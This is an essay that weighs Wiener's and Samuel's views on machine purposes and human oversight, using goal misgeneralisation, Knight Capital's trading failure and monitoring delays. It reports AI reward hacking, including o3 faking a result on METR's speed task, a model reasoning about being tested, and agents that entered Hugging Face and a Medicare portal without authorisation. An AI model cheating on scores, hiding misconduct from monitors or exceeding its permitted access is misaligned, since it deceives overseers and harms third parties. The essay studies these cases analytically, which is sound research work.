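Reward hacking results from a wrongly written score. A system can also learn the wrong goal when it was scored correctly every time; researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

An experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022 shows how a learning machine can depart from its programmer's intentions. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded it only for getting the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it usually went on to the end of the level whether or not it picked up the coin on the way.

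The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but it learned to go to the end instead. In training, both goals had always required the same moves, so the reward could not favour one over the other.

| System | What people wanted | What they wrote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Wins | Ratings that agree with later ratings, and a fixed weight on pieces | A policy that beat Samuel but sometimes got worse in self-play |
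| CoastRunners agent | A finished race | Points from the game | Circling to collect points |
| o3 on METR's speed task | A fast program | A right answer in a short measured time | A copied answer and a false time |
| CoinRun agent | The coin | A reward for the coin | A run to the end of the level |

The CoinRun result is a problem for Samuel's claim that a machine's subsidiary intentions are "derived" from its programmer's. One aim can be derived from another by serving it, as reordering nails serves the aim of keeping a shop stocked. Samuel's examples are of this kind, which makes his position attractive, because a programmer can recognise such aims as his own. But an aim can also be derived only in the sense that a procedure produced it. Running to the end of the level came out of a training procedure that the researchers chose, but when the coin is elsewhere it does not serve what they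 wanted or what they wrote. If Samuel counts this aim as the programmer's intention, he is using "intention" for something that no programmer had in mind, put into the program or would recognise. If he does not, the machine has an aim that is not its programmer's.

The CoinRun result is also a problem for Wiener's advice. The researchers could have been as sure of their purpose as he advised, since they wanted the coin and rewarded the machine for reaching it. His advice assumes that a machine will pursue whatever purpose people put into it. His 1954 warning about the genie came closer to the difficulty, but he did not explain how a learning machine could go wrong when people had made no mistake in their request.

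Samuel could reply that the researchers did make a mistake, because they should have moved the coin around during training. They found that doing so in some levels reduced the problem, so the fix was again a better design. This works if the designers know which two things have always gone together in training. They can see this on the screen in a video game, but nobody has a list of such coincidences for a language model trained on a large part of the written record. People may discover one only when the model encounters a situation where one thing occurs without the other.

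The experiment is small and artificial. An agent running to the end of a game level is little evidence of how often a large language model will learn a wrong goal, and "goal" is the researchers' description of a pattern in the agent's behaviour. But the experiment shows that correct rewards do not guarantee the intended goal. This undermines both Samuel's assurance that any purpose in the machine is its programmer's and Wiener's hope that people can be safe by choosing the right purpose.

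### Are machines still literal-minded?

Large language models seem to have made one part of Wiener's warning obsolete. The library manager could now tell a language model to choose the books the library no longer needs, and it would very probably keep the dictionaries. AI risk researchers disagree about whether this should make people less worried, and the old stories about magic appear again in their arguments.

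One of the stories comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until the future its user has described comes about. The user's elderly mother is in a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from its centre. The device can satisfy this request by throwing her out. It also has an Emergency Regret Button, and is set to make any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. A burning beam then falls on the user just as he reaches for the button, which again satisfies the device's settings because the button is never pressed.

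Nate Soares of MIRI also used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener had cited, in a 2017 talk. In the Disney version he used, Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued against this picture in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He pointed out that instructions can fail because they don't capture what a person means, or because whoever receives them doesn't want to carry them out. The monkey's paw illustrates the first failure and Wiener's clever slave the second. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that the first had turned out much easier. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released that year, generally did what users meant instead of what they literally said. He did not expect near-future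 systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

Barnett claimed that GPT-4 can tell people what they value as well as understand it, but he did not claim that it shares their values. Understanding hidden inside a machine would be of limited use, because the machine might lie or stay silent. But anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and Barnett thought its answers came close to an average person's judgement. People could use such a model as a statement of human values that nobody could have written by hand. If he is right, language models provide the better instructions that Samuel's cure calls for.

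Yudkowsky replied below the post that he had never thought a highly intelligent machine would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that the difficulty is getting the right thing "into the AI's preferences" rather than into its predictions. He thought this was harder because human wishes are complex, so there is more to get across.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave a reason for this in 2013, in a passage that Barnett quotes. Programmers set a system's goal at the beginning, when they do not fully understand human values and the system is not yet clever enough to help. That goal still governs the machine after it has become clever enough to see their mistake. The machine could then explain exactly what they had meant but have no reason to act on it. Bensinger's argument relies on the same point as Samuel's reply, that the first instruction in the chain always comes from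 a person. Samuel found this reassuring, but it is the main reason to worry if the first instruction is wrong and everything later derives from it.

Barnett answered that this is still a story about a badly written objective, since Bensinger's machine faithfully pursues the goal it was given. He argued that programmers who can consult a language model about human values have a better chance of writing a good objective. Someone objected that a short piece of code could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody would regard that as progress. Others replied that a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. This reply seems stronger to me than the objection, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point, because a system can consult good advice and still pursue something else.

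On METR's speed task, o3 made a plan that it recognised went against the user's intention, which is the combination that Yudkowsky and Bensinger described. Barnett can fairly answer that o3 cheated in fewer than one in a hundred runs on the broader set of tasks, so it usually did what people meant. He had also predicted that the ability to carry out people's intentions would become more apparent as models improved. Three years later, METR found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts against a simple version of that prediction, though the cheating was on programming tasks with a score to exploit and not on ordinary requests.

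Some of the disagreement is about what it means for a machine to care. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but thought the real question was whether powerful systems would keep caring in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger pressure to achieve results. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that nobody could talk out of its rules, without relying on separate filters to catch bad requests and answers.

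Both sides expect models to give sensible answers to moral questions, so such answers cannot settle the dispute. Researchers would need tasks in which a model can correctly state what the user meant, the score rewards something else, and the model has no reason to think that anyone will check. Some of these tasks would have to be unlike anything in its training. If cheating on them fell towards zero as models became more capable, Barnett's optimism would have strong support. If capable models still stated the user's intention correctly but acted against it, the problem would be the one Yudkowsky describes.

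Such tests are hard to arrange. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment in which it was being tested. A drop in detected cheating could also mean that models had learned to hide it, and METR says it might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour. Wiener said that even a cart steering towards a light had a purpose. By that standard, researchers can learn a good deal about a model's purpose by moving the coin and watching where the model goes, without having to decide whether it really cares about anything.

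## Can people step in before the harm is done?

Watching what a machine does protects people only if they can stop it in time. Samuel's reply suggests that they can, since a person wrote every instruction. Wiener thought it depends on how fast the machine works. Samuel knew that his program worked much faster than a person but saw no danger in this, and for checkers he was right, because losing a game harms no one.

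### Loss and delay

Suppose a machine does harm at a steady rate *r*. The people responsible need some time to notice the harm, more time to understand what is causing it, and more again to stop it. The loss is then

*L* = *r* × (*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub>)

For Samuel's program *r* is zero, so delay doesn't matter. In a nuclear war nearly all the harm comes at once, so any delay is too long. Most machines fall between the two. One example is Wiener's bottle factory, which makes more than its owner can sell. The figures in the table are invented. The unsold bottles cost the owner $2,000 a day. He needs 30 days to notice that stock is piling up, 10 to work out that the cause is the factory's target rather than a slow month, and 5 to stop the lines.

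| Factory | Loss per day | Days to notice | Days to understand | Days to stop | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | $2,000 | 30 | 10 | 5 | $90,000 |
| Ten times faster | $20,000 | 30 | 10 | 5 | $900,000 |
| Ten times faster, with daily sales reports | $20,000 | 1 | 10 | 5 | $320,000 |
| Ten times faster, with room for two days' surplus | $20,000 | – | – | – | $40,000 |

If the factory speeds up and the owner doesn't, his loss grows in proportion. To keep it at $90,000, he would have to notice the problem, understand it and stop it within four and a half days. Daily reports remove most of the delay, but he still needs fifteen days to understand the problem and stop it, so he loses at least $300,000.

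The small storeroom is a better safeguard than the reports. When it is full, the lines have to stop, even if nobody has noticed or understood the problem. But somebody had to choose its size beforehand, and it guards only against making more bottles than the factory sells. It would not stop the lines if the factory sold every bottle and half of them were cracked.

Real harm rarely builds up this evenly. The formula also leaves out what happens after the stop. The owner may sell his surplus next year, but other harm is permanent. This is why Wiener worried about machines whose action is irrevocable as well as fast.

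### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital Americas lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

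The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the market. A technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when the order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the program. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending out smaller orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were full, but this information never reached the software that was sending orders. In Wiener's terms, the machine had lost its feedback, and like the apprentice's broom it carried on after the job was done.

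Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though the final figure depended on the prices Knight got when it closed these positions.

Knight had its first warning before any harm began. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the old program. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

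Knight's senior staff quickly noticed an unusual position building up at the opening, but took longer to understand it. The shares were piling up in an account that held positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen ran late when trading was heavy. The screen also didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. Knight had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the software went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program on those servers as well.

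The people in charge at Knight had built the machine, were watching it, and had the power to turn it off, and they still lost $460 million. This supports Wiener's warning. It also shows that the problem he described can arise without a learning machine, since Knight's software learned nothing and was following instructions that the firm had forgotten.

The episode also gives Samuel some support. The SEC thought that an ordinary precaution, having a second person check the installation, could have prevented it. The software ran for 45 minutes because Knight relied on people to stop it, and people are slow at that job. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop would have worked within a second or so. Knight already had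 such stops for some of one trading group's strategies.

The SEC drew a conclusion close to Wiener's. It wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", and that risk management has to keep pace with the computers. Its rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders beyond limits set in advance, so people have time to choose the limits and a separate machine applies them.

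### Two incidents in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered outside computer systems. Two cases involving OpenAI have fairly well established dates. One concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and the other concerns a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

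| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knows that its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | About 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of OpenAI's part | 21 July | 24 September |
| Time from access to OpenAI's knowing | 9 days | Up to 54 days |

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, according to its co-founder Thomas Wolf, quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. So OpenAI found out a week after it was over. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. Reuters' sources put the companies' first exchange about the incident at around 20 July, perhaps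 because they counted only talks about OpenAI's own part. OpenAI told Reuters that its report contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were. The public learned of OpenAI's part from its statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the Medicare dates in order, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access happened on 18 June, American time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, so some of them may have known a little earlier.

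Much of the later delay came from people waiting for other people, not from the speed of machines. These waits took up at least 34 of the 88 days between the access and the agency's confirmation. OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the incident before it e-mailed the agency that runs the portal. The agency's staff saw the e-mail about 36 hours later and took four more days to confirm the problem. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the e-mail.

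The harm seems to have been small. According to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), the defence minister said the portal held only combined figures on health care use, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's patient records had been opened. But this was luck, because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew enough during those weeks to limit the harm if the portal had held something worse.

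### Where stopping worked

Hugging Face stopped the attack a week before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a freely downloadable AI model made in China.

This counts against the gloomier reading of Wiener in two ways. First, the people a machine harms can also act, although Wiener usually wrote as if the people who started it had to correct it. Those harmed may even have better information. OpenAI would have had to find the incident among its many test runs, while Hugging Face had it on its own computers. Second, people can use machines to correct machines, so they need not work at human speed. In the formula, a machine that helps find the cause shortens the middle delay, the one that cost Knight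 so much.

It doesn't restore Samuel's picture, though, since the programmers were never in charge. This kind of defence also depends on the victim's skill. Hugging Face is a technology company, whereas the Australian government's systems detected nothing. Jose and Thomas report that the official investigation would examine why.

These cases are a biased sample, because regulators don't investigate and newspapers don't report a mistake that somebody catches in the first second. Knight had controls against mistaken orders at several earlier points in its system, and they may have stopped many of these. The cases show that people sometimes step in too late, but not how often.

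### Purpose or monitoring?

OpenAI said of the Australian incident that its models "took actions we did not intend", so something had gone wrong with the purpose. But one could well call the delay a failure of ordinary monitoring. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack through its own records and discovered the Medicare access by reviewing past runs. Knight's e-mails were also available to read. On this view, a company that checked its logs every day would have known within a day, and Wiener's warning amounts to advice about routine monitoring.

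But the routine gets harder as the machines get faster. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often tests several models at once, and that the tests run so fast and produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. People can then read only a sample. Suppose, for illustration, that they read one record in twenty. The chance that they have seen at least one of *n* harmful actions is

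1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

After 14 harmful actions, the chance that the readers have seen at least one is just over one half, and after 45 it is about 90%. A sample therefore catches a fault that keeps repeating. Knight's software was making nearly 1,500 unwanted trades a second, and anyone comparing a handful of them with the customers' orders would have seen the fault. But if the machine does the harmful thing only once, the readers will miss it 19 times out of 20.

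To find rare events, people have to search the records, and they must know what to look for. OpenAI recorded the Medicare access about three weeks after it had traced the Hugging Face attack, so by then it may have had a better idea of what to look for. Machine speed therefore contributed to the delay by making the evidence hard to find in the records, not by leaving people too little time to stop the machine.

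In the formula, a wrong purpose makes the rate of harm positive, and poor monitoring lengthens the delay. People can reduce the loss by improving the purpose or the monitoring. Samuel's confidence is reasonable where monitoring is as good as his was.

### Knowing when to switch it off

Wiener took up the off switch directly in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), in a new chapter on learning machines. Wiener had heard "again and again" that such machines bring no new danger because people can turn them off when they feel like it. "But can we?" he asked. As in his 1960 essay, he answered that people must first know when to do it, and he added that having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know. (Whether the machine would let them use the switch is a separate question, which AI researchers have since modelled mathematically.)

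Wiener thought the checkers program's victory over its programmer already implied this. Samuel could see the whole board at every move, but someone who loses to a better player often discovers his mistake several moves after he made it. Similarly, a supervisor can have all the facts about a machine and still not recognise when to stop it.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Wiener gives an example in which the winner has no apparent advantage in speed. A mongoose almost always kills a cobra, though he saw no reason to think it moves faster or more accurately than the snake. The mongoose feints, the snake strikes, and the mongoose dodges. The feints come earlier and earlier in the snake's rhythm, until the mongoose bites while the snake is stretched out and cannot recover. Wiener compares the mongoose to a learning machine because it bases its moves on a good part of the fight so far, whereas the cobra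 makes each strike separately.

The example weakens his own emphasis on time, because if a learner can beat an opponent of equal speed, slowing the machine down will not always be enough. It also gives people some hope, because an expert can learn to beat a chess machine whose policy is fixed. A slow supervisor who remembers past games may likewise come to know a fast machine quite well, provided it stays the same.

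### Wiener's remedies

Wiener proposed several remedies in the chapter, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), and in an interview that U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964. He died less than a month later, on 18 March, according to The Marginalian's *Moral Wisdom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. His premise was that machines act faster than people can follow, so all of his remedies have to work under that condition.

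**Checking the criterion.** In the interview Wiener repeated his warning about war games, that the criterion for winning must be what people really want "and not a formalization of what you want". In *Cybernetics* he had explained why soldiers might get this wrong. People have prejudices and emotional compromises that let them "call destruction by the name of victory", but a machine cannot be expected to share these, so a general cannot rely on them when he sets the criterion.

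Speed does not weaken this remedy, because people can check a criterion before they start the machine, when being slow does no harm. But they would have to foresee a great deal. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, says that people normally get what they want by comparing partial results with what they had expected, so that the feedback "goes through us" and they can turn back. If they hand over the whole process, the designers must foresee every step, which Wiener thinks people cannot do. Even a correct criterion can fail, as it did with the CoinRun agent.

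Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. The handle would help if he saw a tree ahead early enough, but the driver in his 1960 essay had complete control of the car and still hit a wall.

An automatic stop avoids this difficulty. Wiener discusses "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought them legitimate against a danger people already understand, but of very little value against one they have not recognised. Knight's history supports his view. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It added safeguards to that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of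 them did.

Automatic stops are still the best remedy for speed. They also cover more cases than Wiener allowed, because a stop can respond to the size of an effect even when nobody knows the cause. A limit on Knight's total position would have worked whatever had gone wrong with the software. But some harms have no such total to measure. It is hard to say, for example, what number would have risen when an agent read the files on a government website.

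Wiener proposed mixed systems in which people do part of the work rather than simply stand by a switch. His main example is translation. A machine needs some criterion of a good translation, and he did not believe that linguists could write one down as a set of rules. One test, which he called necessary but not sufficient, is to have a machine translate English into Danish and a second, independent machine translate the result back, so that someone who knows English can compare the two English texts. A better plan was to have an expert translator teach the machine by correcting it. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose.

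Wiener thought the same applied even more strongly to medical diagnosis. A machine might pick out facts for the doctor to use, but one that completed the diagnosis alone by a fixed policy would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths.

Wiener's artificial hand is an example of what he wanted. Motors move the hand in response to signals from the muscles left in the arm, and pressure gauges in the fingers drive vibrators against the skin, so that the wearer can learn to feel what he touches. This feedback makes him better off than the patient with ataxia. The design works because the hand moves no faster than the wearer wants it to.

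Translation and diagnosis resemble the hand in this respect, since nothing happens until the expert or the doctor has chosen. For these jobs the remedy works even if Wiener's premise is true, but the work can go no faster than the person checking it. If a machine drafts 1,000 sentences an hour and the translator can judge 100, the office either produces 100 an hour or lets 900 go out unread. Wiener accepted the lower output, and expected the translator to get through considerably more work than he could without the machine. But he also thought the machine might eventually learn enough to work without the translator, except perhaps for an occasional refresher course. People would then stop checking every sentence because the machine had usually been right, and they would be back to reading a small sample.

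In the interview, Wiener called training a machine on artificial criteria to decide when to start a nuclear war "top-level foolishness". He wanted machines that would work out what would happen if people pushed the button in many different circumstances, and tell them when not to push it.

This leaves the decision with a person, but perhaps only in name. That person would depend on information that machines had processed, might have only a few minutes, and could not check the machines' reasoning. Wiener also saw that expert judges could not help here, because "there are no experts in atomic war". So human judges work well in translation, where mistakes usually do little harm, and worst in atomic war, the case that frightened Wiener most.

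The second half of his proposal is more robust. A machine that may only say "don't" can safely work at any speed, because a mistaken "don't" leaves things as they were. Trading limits work the same way. In a nuclear standoff, though, a government that fears losing its weapons to a first strike will see a mistaken "don't" as a disaster too. Wiener did not address this objection in the interview.

Wiener called people "gadget worshipers" if they admired machines for being free of human limitations. In *God and Golem* he suspected that many of them also wanted to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions by leaving them to a device that nobody fully understands but everybody takes to be objective. He compared this to mixing blank cartridges with the live ones given to a firing squad, and he expected the official who pushes the button in the next war to ease his conscience in the same way.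 He told *U.S. News* that people used computers intelligently in only 10 per cent of cases, but gave no source for the figure.

This warning holds however fast machines are. It offers no method for shortening a delay, but it helps explain why delays stay long. Someone who buys a machine because it needs no attention will be reluctant to pay people to watch it. At Knight, nobody's job included reading the e-mails, which is enough to explain the delay whether or not the staff worshipped machines.

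Near the end of the interview, Wiener was asked how anyone could restrain further automation. He answered that people had held back advances more than once, and that it "isn't necessary, if we make a new weapon, to use it immediately". He also thought it might be wiser in some situations not to use an automatic machine at all. Time spent thinking before the machine starts adds nothing to the loss, so this advice fits his premise better than any handle or judge. Waiting costs the owner whatever the machine would have earned, and more if a competitor goes ahead. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies AI agents, raised this problem with Reuters after the Hugging Face attack. He asked how much AI companies will invest in burdensome security measures while they race to release the best and fastest models, and concluded that governments would have to oversee them.

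## Were the warnings neglected, and why?

The researchers who built AI systems knew who Wiener was but did little with his warnings. He had an audience outside their field. Journalists and critics wrote about him throughout the 1950s and 1960s, and he described his remedies to the readers of a national news magazine less than a month before he died. Philosophers later claimed him as a founder.

### A famous man

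Within a few years of *Cybernetics*, Time wrote that Wiener had gone from being a "longhair" to a prophet with an audience of "shorthaired, hardheaded businessmen". His essay in *Science* made headlines in 1960. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats the essay as the symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines, and reports that *God and Golem* was widely read and reviewed. In 1961 Felicia Lamport published a comic poem, "A Sigh for Cybernetics", in which thinking machines defy their makers until scientists fear "they'll make mincemeat of Wieners", a pun that relies on readers knowing Wiener's name.

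Wiener remained famous after his death. The Times obituary called him a distinguished mathematician, and one contributor remembered him talking endlessly to a spellbound group of undergraduates late at night in an Oxford college. Time's *The Cybernated Generation* quoted his warning that machines may help people but will make "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence".

But admirers often passed on a different warning from the one about purposes. In Pathfinders' *Norbert Weiner*, a broadcast made after Wiener's death, the presenter said that Wiener had seen grave dangers unless people could re-establish the line between men and machines. Hong's other examples from the decade are not about a machine that does harm by carrying out a request exactly, either. The critic Lewis Mumford argued in 1964 that automation had freed authoritarian systems from their dependence on people who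 sometimes disobeyed. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an intelligent computer takes over the world and enslaves people. Hong also does not show that Mumford or the film-makers took anything from the essay.

### Who used the essay

AI researchers could easily have read the exchange. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the American military, listed both Wiener's essay and Samuel's reply in his survey *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman reprinted the survey in *Computers and Thought* (1963), the first well-known anthology of AI research. They also reprinted Samuel's checkers paper, but Wiener's essay appeared in the book only as a reference.

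The statistician I. J. Good came close to Wiener's subject in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine much cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. He did not mention Wiener in the paper, although Wiener had discussed the control of learning machines in *Science* five years earlier. Good may have thought his point was different, since Wiener had not written about machines that design better machines.

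Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, did use Wiener's essay in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He quoted its passage about understanding that comes too late, and wrote that what Wiener had described as a possibility had already happened. His evidence was large programs that teams had written over many years and that nobody fully understood any longer. The cause he found was more ordinary than Wiener's, because people could lose their understanding of a program even if it didn't learn or work especially fast.

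Weizenbaum took up the part of the essay about understanding and made much less use of the part about purposes. He was also attacking the ambitions of AI research, so AI researchers who encountered the warning through him encountered it as part of a quarrel. The AI researcher John McCarthy later remarked that Weizenbaum and the MIT hackers disliked each other.

### A founder of computer ethics

Philosophers have given Wiener the most recognition. Bynum credits him with founding information ethics, the study of moral questions raised by information technology. He finds an account of the good life in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in which people flourish by learning, reasoning and adapting. From this account follow principles of justice, which require that people be free to develop their abilities, that a rule remain fair if two people change places, that people show goodwill toward all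 humanity, and that society limit freedom no more than it must.

Bynum then describes later work that resembles Wiener's. In the mid-1970s Walter Maner noticed in his medical ethics classes that computers often made ethical problems worse or changed them, and he created a university course called "Computer Ethics". James Moor argued in 1985 that computers let people do things nobody had done before, which leaves "policy vacuums" that need filling. Bynum says that their methods are similar to Wiener's, but not that they got their ideas from him. Maner seems to have reached his by watching his own students' cases. Wiener was certainly first, but that does not show that the field grew out of his work.

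Even this branch of philosophy paid little attention to the problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose. Bynum's "clearest and most fully worked out example" of Wiener's method is the automatic factory and the workers it would displace. He gives one sentence to the danger of letting game-playing computers set military strategy.

### The evidence of neglect in AI research

In technical AI research, the evidence of neglect is mostly the silence of leading researchers, though there is some direct testimony. Seymour Papert did not regard Wiener as a leader in the field. According to McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had known Wiener personally, said that Wiener had not influenced him because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas. Much later, *Norbert Wiener's paper “Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation”*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, presented the essay's overlap with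 current worries about AI risk as a striking discovery. This suggests that AI researchers had not been discussing the essay all along.

Writers could explain this silence in at least six ways, which differ in whose neglect they cover and when.

| Explanation | Whose neglect it could explain | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The public heard a warning about jobs | The public's | 1950s |
| Computer makers preferred to say that machines only obey | The public's | 1950s and early 1960s |
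| AI's founders kept apart from cybernetics | Researchers' | From 1956 |
| Wiener's politics and quarrels cost him standing | Researchers' | From 1947 |
| Programs made of written rules seemed to prove Samuel right | Researchers' | 1960s to 1980s |
| AI progressed too slowly to seem dangerous | Both | 1970s and 1980s |

### A warning about jobs

Wiener himself did a lot to make people think of jobs. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American auto workers' union, about the social consequences of automatic machinery, in a letter published online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. He said he had made repeated attempts to get in touch. That same month he was losing his chance to print the story of the monkey's paw, his warning about wishes, in the *New York Times*, so its readers did not see it that year.

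Journalists understood the first warning, about automatic factories. Time called it his "standard warning", and another Time article of around 1950 described factories with artificial brains that would order the raw materials, pay the bills, blow the whistle and pay any remaining workers. Readers could see this warning coming true. By Hong's figures, American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. In 1964 Burck listed three fears about computers and named unemployment as the one that worried columnists and commentators. In the preface to *God and Golem*, Wiener counted unemployment from automation as an existing problem.

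The explanation works less well for the 1960s. When U.S. News & World Report interviewed Wiener in 1964, only two of its more than thirty questions were directly about jobs, and four were about war. Others were about whether machines would get the upper hand or "thinking robots" would take over the earth. The headlines of 1960 and Lamport's poem were also about machines taking over. The public seems to have heard first that machines would take people's jobs and later that they would rebel, and a reader could worry about both without considering the bottle factory.

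The record therefore supports this explanation for the general public, mostly in the 1950s. It can't explain any neglect by researchers, who read *Science* and did not depend on *Time* to learn what Wiener had said.

### What computer makers wanted people to believe

Companies that sold computers had an obvious reason to tell customers that machines only follow their instructions. The Saturday Evening Post's *You’re Not Very Smart After All* (1950) included a picture of IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, reassuring readers that machines would not replace scientists. Ten years later, newspapers reported Samuel's view as IBM's.

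But people also made this denial without a commercial motive. In the same magazine article, Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's Computation Laboratory, was infuriated by talk of mechanical brains and said that computers "can't think any more than a stone". Ada Lovelace had said much the same in 1843, before there were computers to sell. Samuel still held his view in 1981, long after he had left IBM.

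Another academic, Robert Fano, was building a very large computer system at MIT. Just before the interview with Wiener, U.S. News printed Fano's comparison of the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in the hands of an irresponsible person. He thought stopping computers would be like trying to keep a river from flowing to the sea, and recommended building dams to control the flow. The knife comparison is a poor answer to Wiener, because the owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's example is not irresponsible. IBM's influence is not needed to explain Fano's mistake.

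The commercial interest was real and may explain why newspapers gave the reassuring view so much space, but its effect is conjecture. To show that it caused the neglect of Wiener's warnings, someone would have to find people who believed the reassurance because of the companies and would otherwise have taken him seriously.

### AI without cybernetics

In the summer of 1956 McCarthy, Minsky and others held a research project at Dartmouth College that historians usually treat as the founding of AI. Three decades later, McCarthy (1988) wrote in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* that one reason for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was to "escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, the kind that Wiener's light-seeking cart used. He also wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener "as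 a guru" or arguing with him.

This is the best evidence for any of the six explanations, because one of the people concerned gives his own reason. But McCarthy was recalling a choice he had made more than thirty years earlier, and he called this only "one of the reasons". He objected to analog feedback and to Wiener's company, and did not mention warnings. He could not have been avoiding the 1960 essay, because Wiener had not yet written it.

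The cyberneticians and the Dartmouth group were also less separate than the name "artificial intelligence" suggests. According to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a self-published history, those who came to Dartmouth included Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on anti-aircraft prediction, and two other leading cyberneticians, Warren McCulloch and Ross Ashby. The history attributes Wiener's absence to a reaction against cybernetics led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, while McCarthy's recollection emphasizes his own choice of name. Samuel also attended, four years before he answered Wiener in *Science*, so he was part of the field from its start while Wiener was outside it.

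McCarthy also named a substantive difference. The Dartmouth researchers stressed programming general-purpose computers, whereas in his view Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby had thought about building special machines. This distinction was fair in 1956, but by 1960 it no longer separated Wiener from AI, because Wiener's main example was a program running on an IBM computer.

McCarthy also supplied some evidence that the neglect was ordinary. At a panel on the history of AI, probably in 1979, he asked which of the pioneers had read Alan Turing's 1950 paper early in their work, and none had. Turing's approach was very close to theirs, and nobody had chosen the field's name to get away from him. If they missed Turing, they could have missed Wiener without any special reason. But Wiener was much more famous than Turing in the 1950s, so ignorance of his work is less likely.

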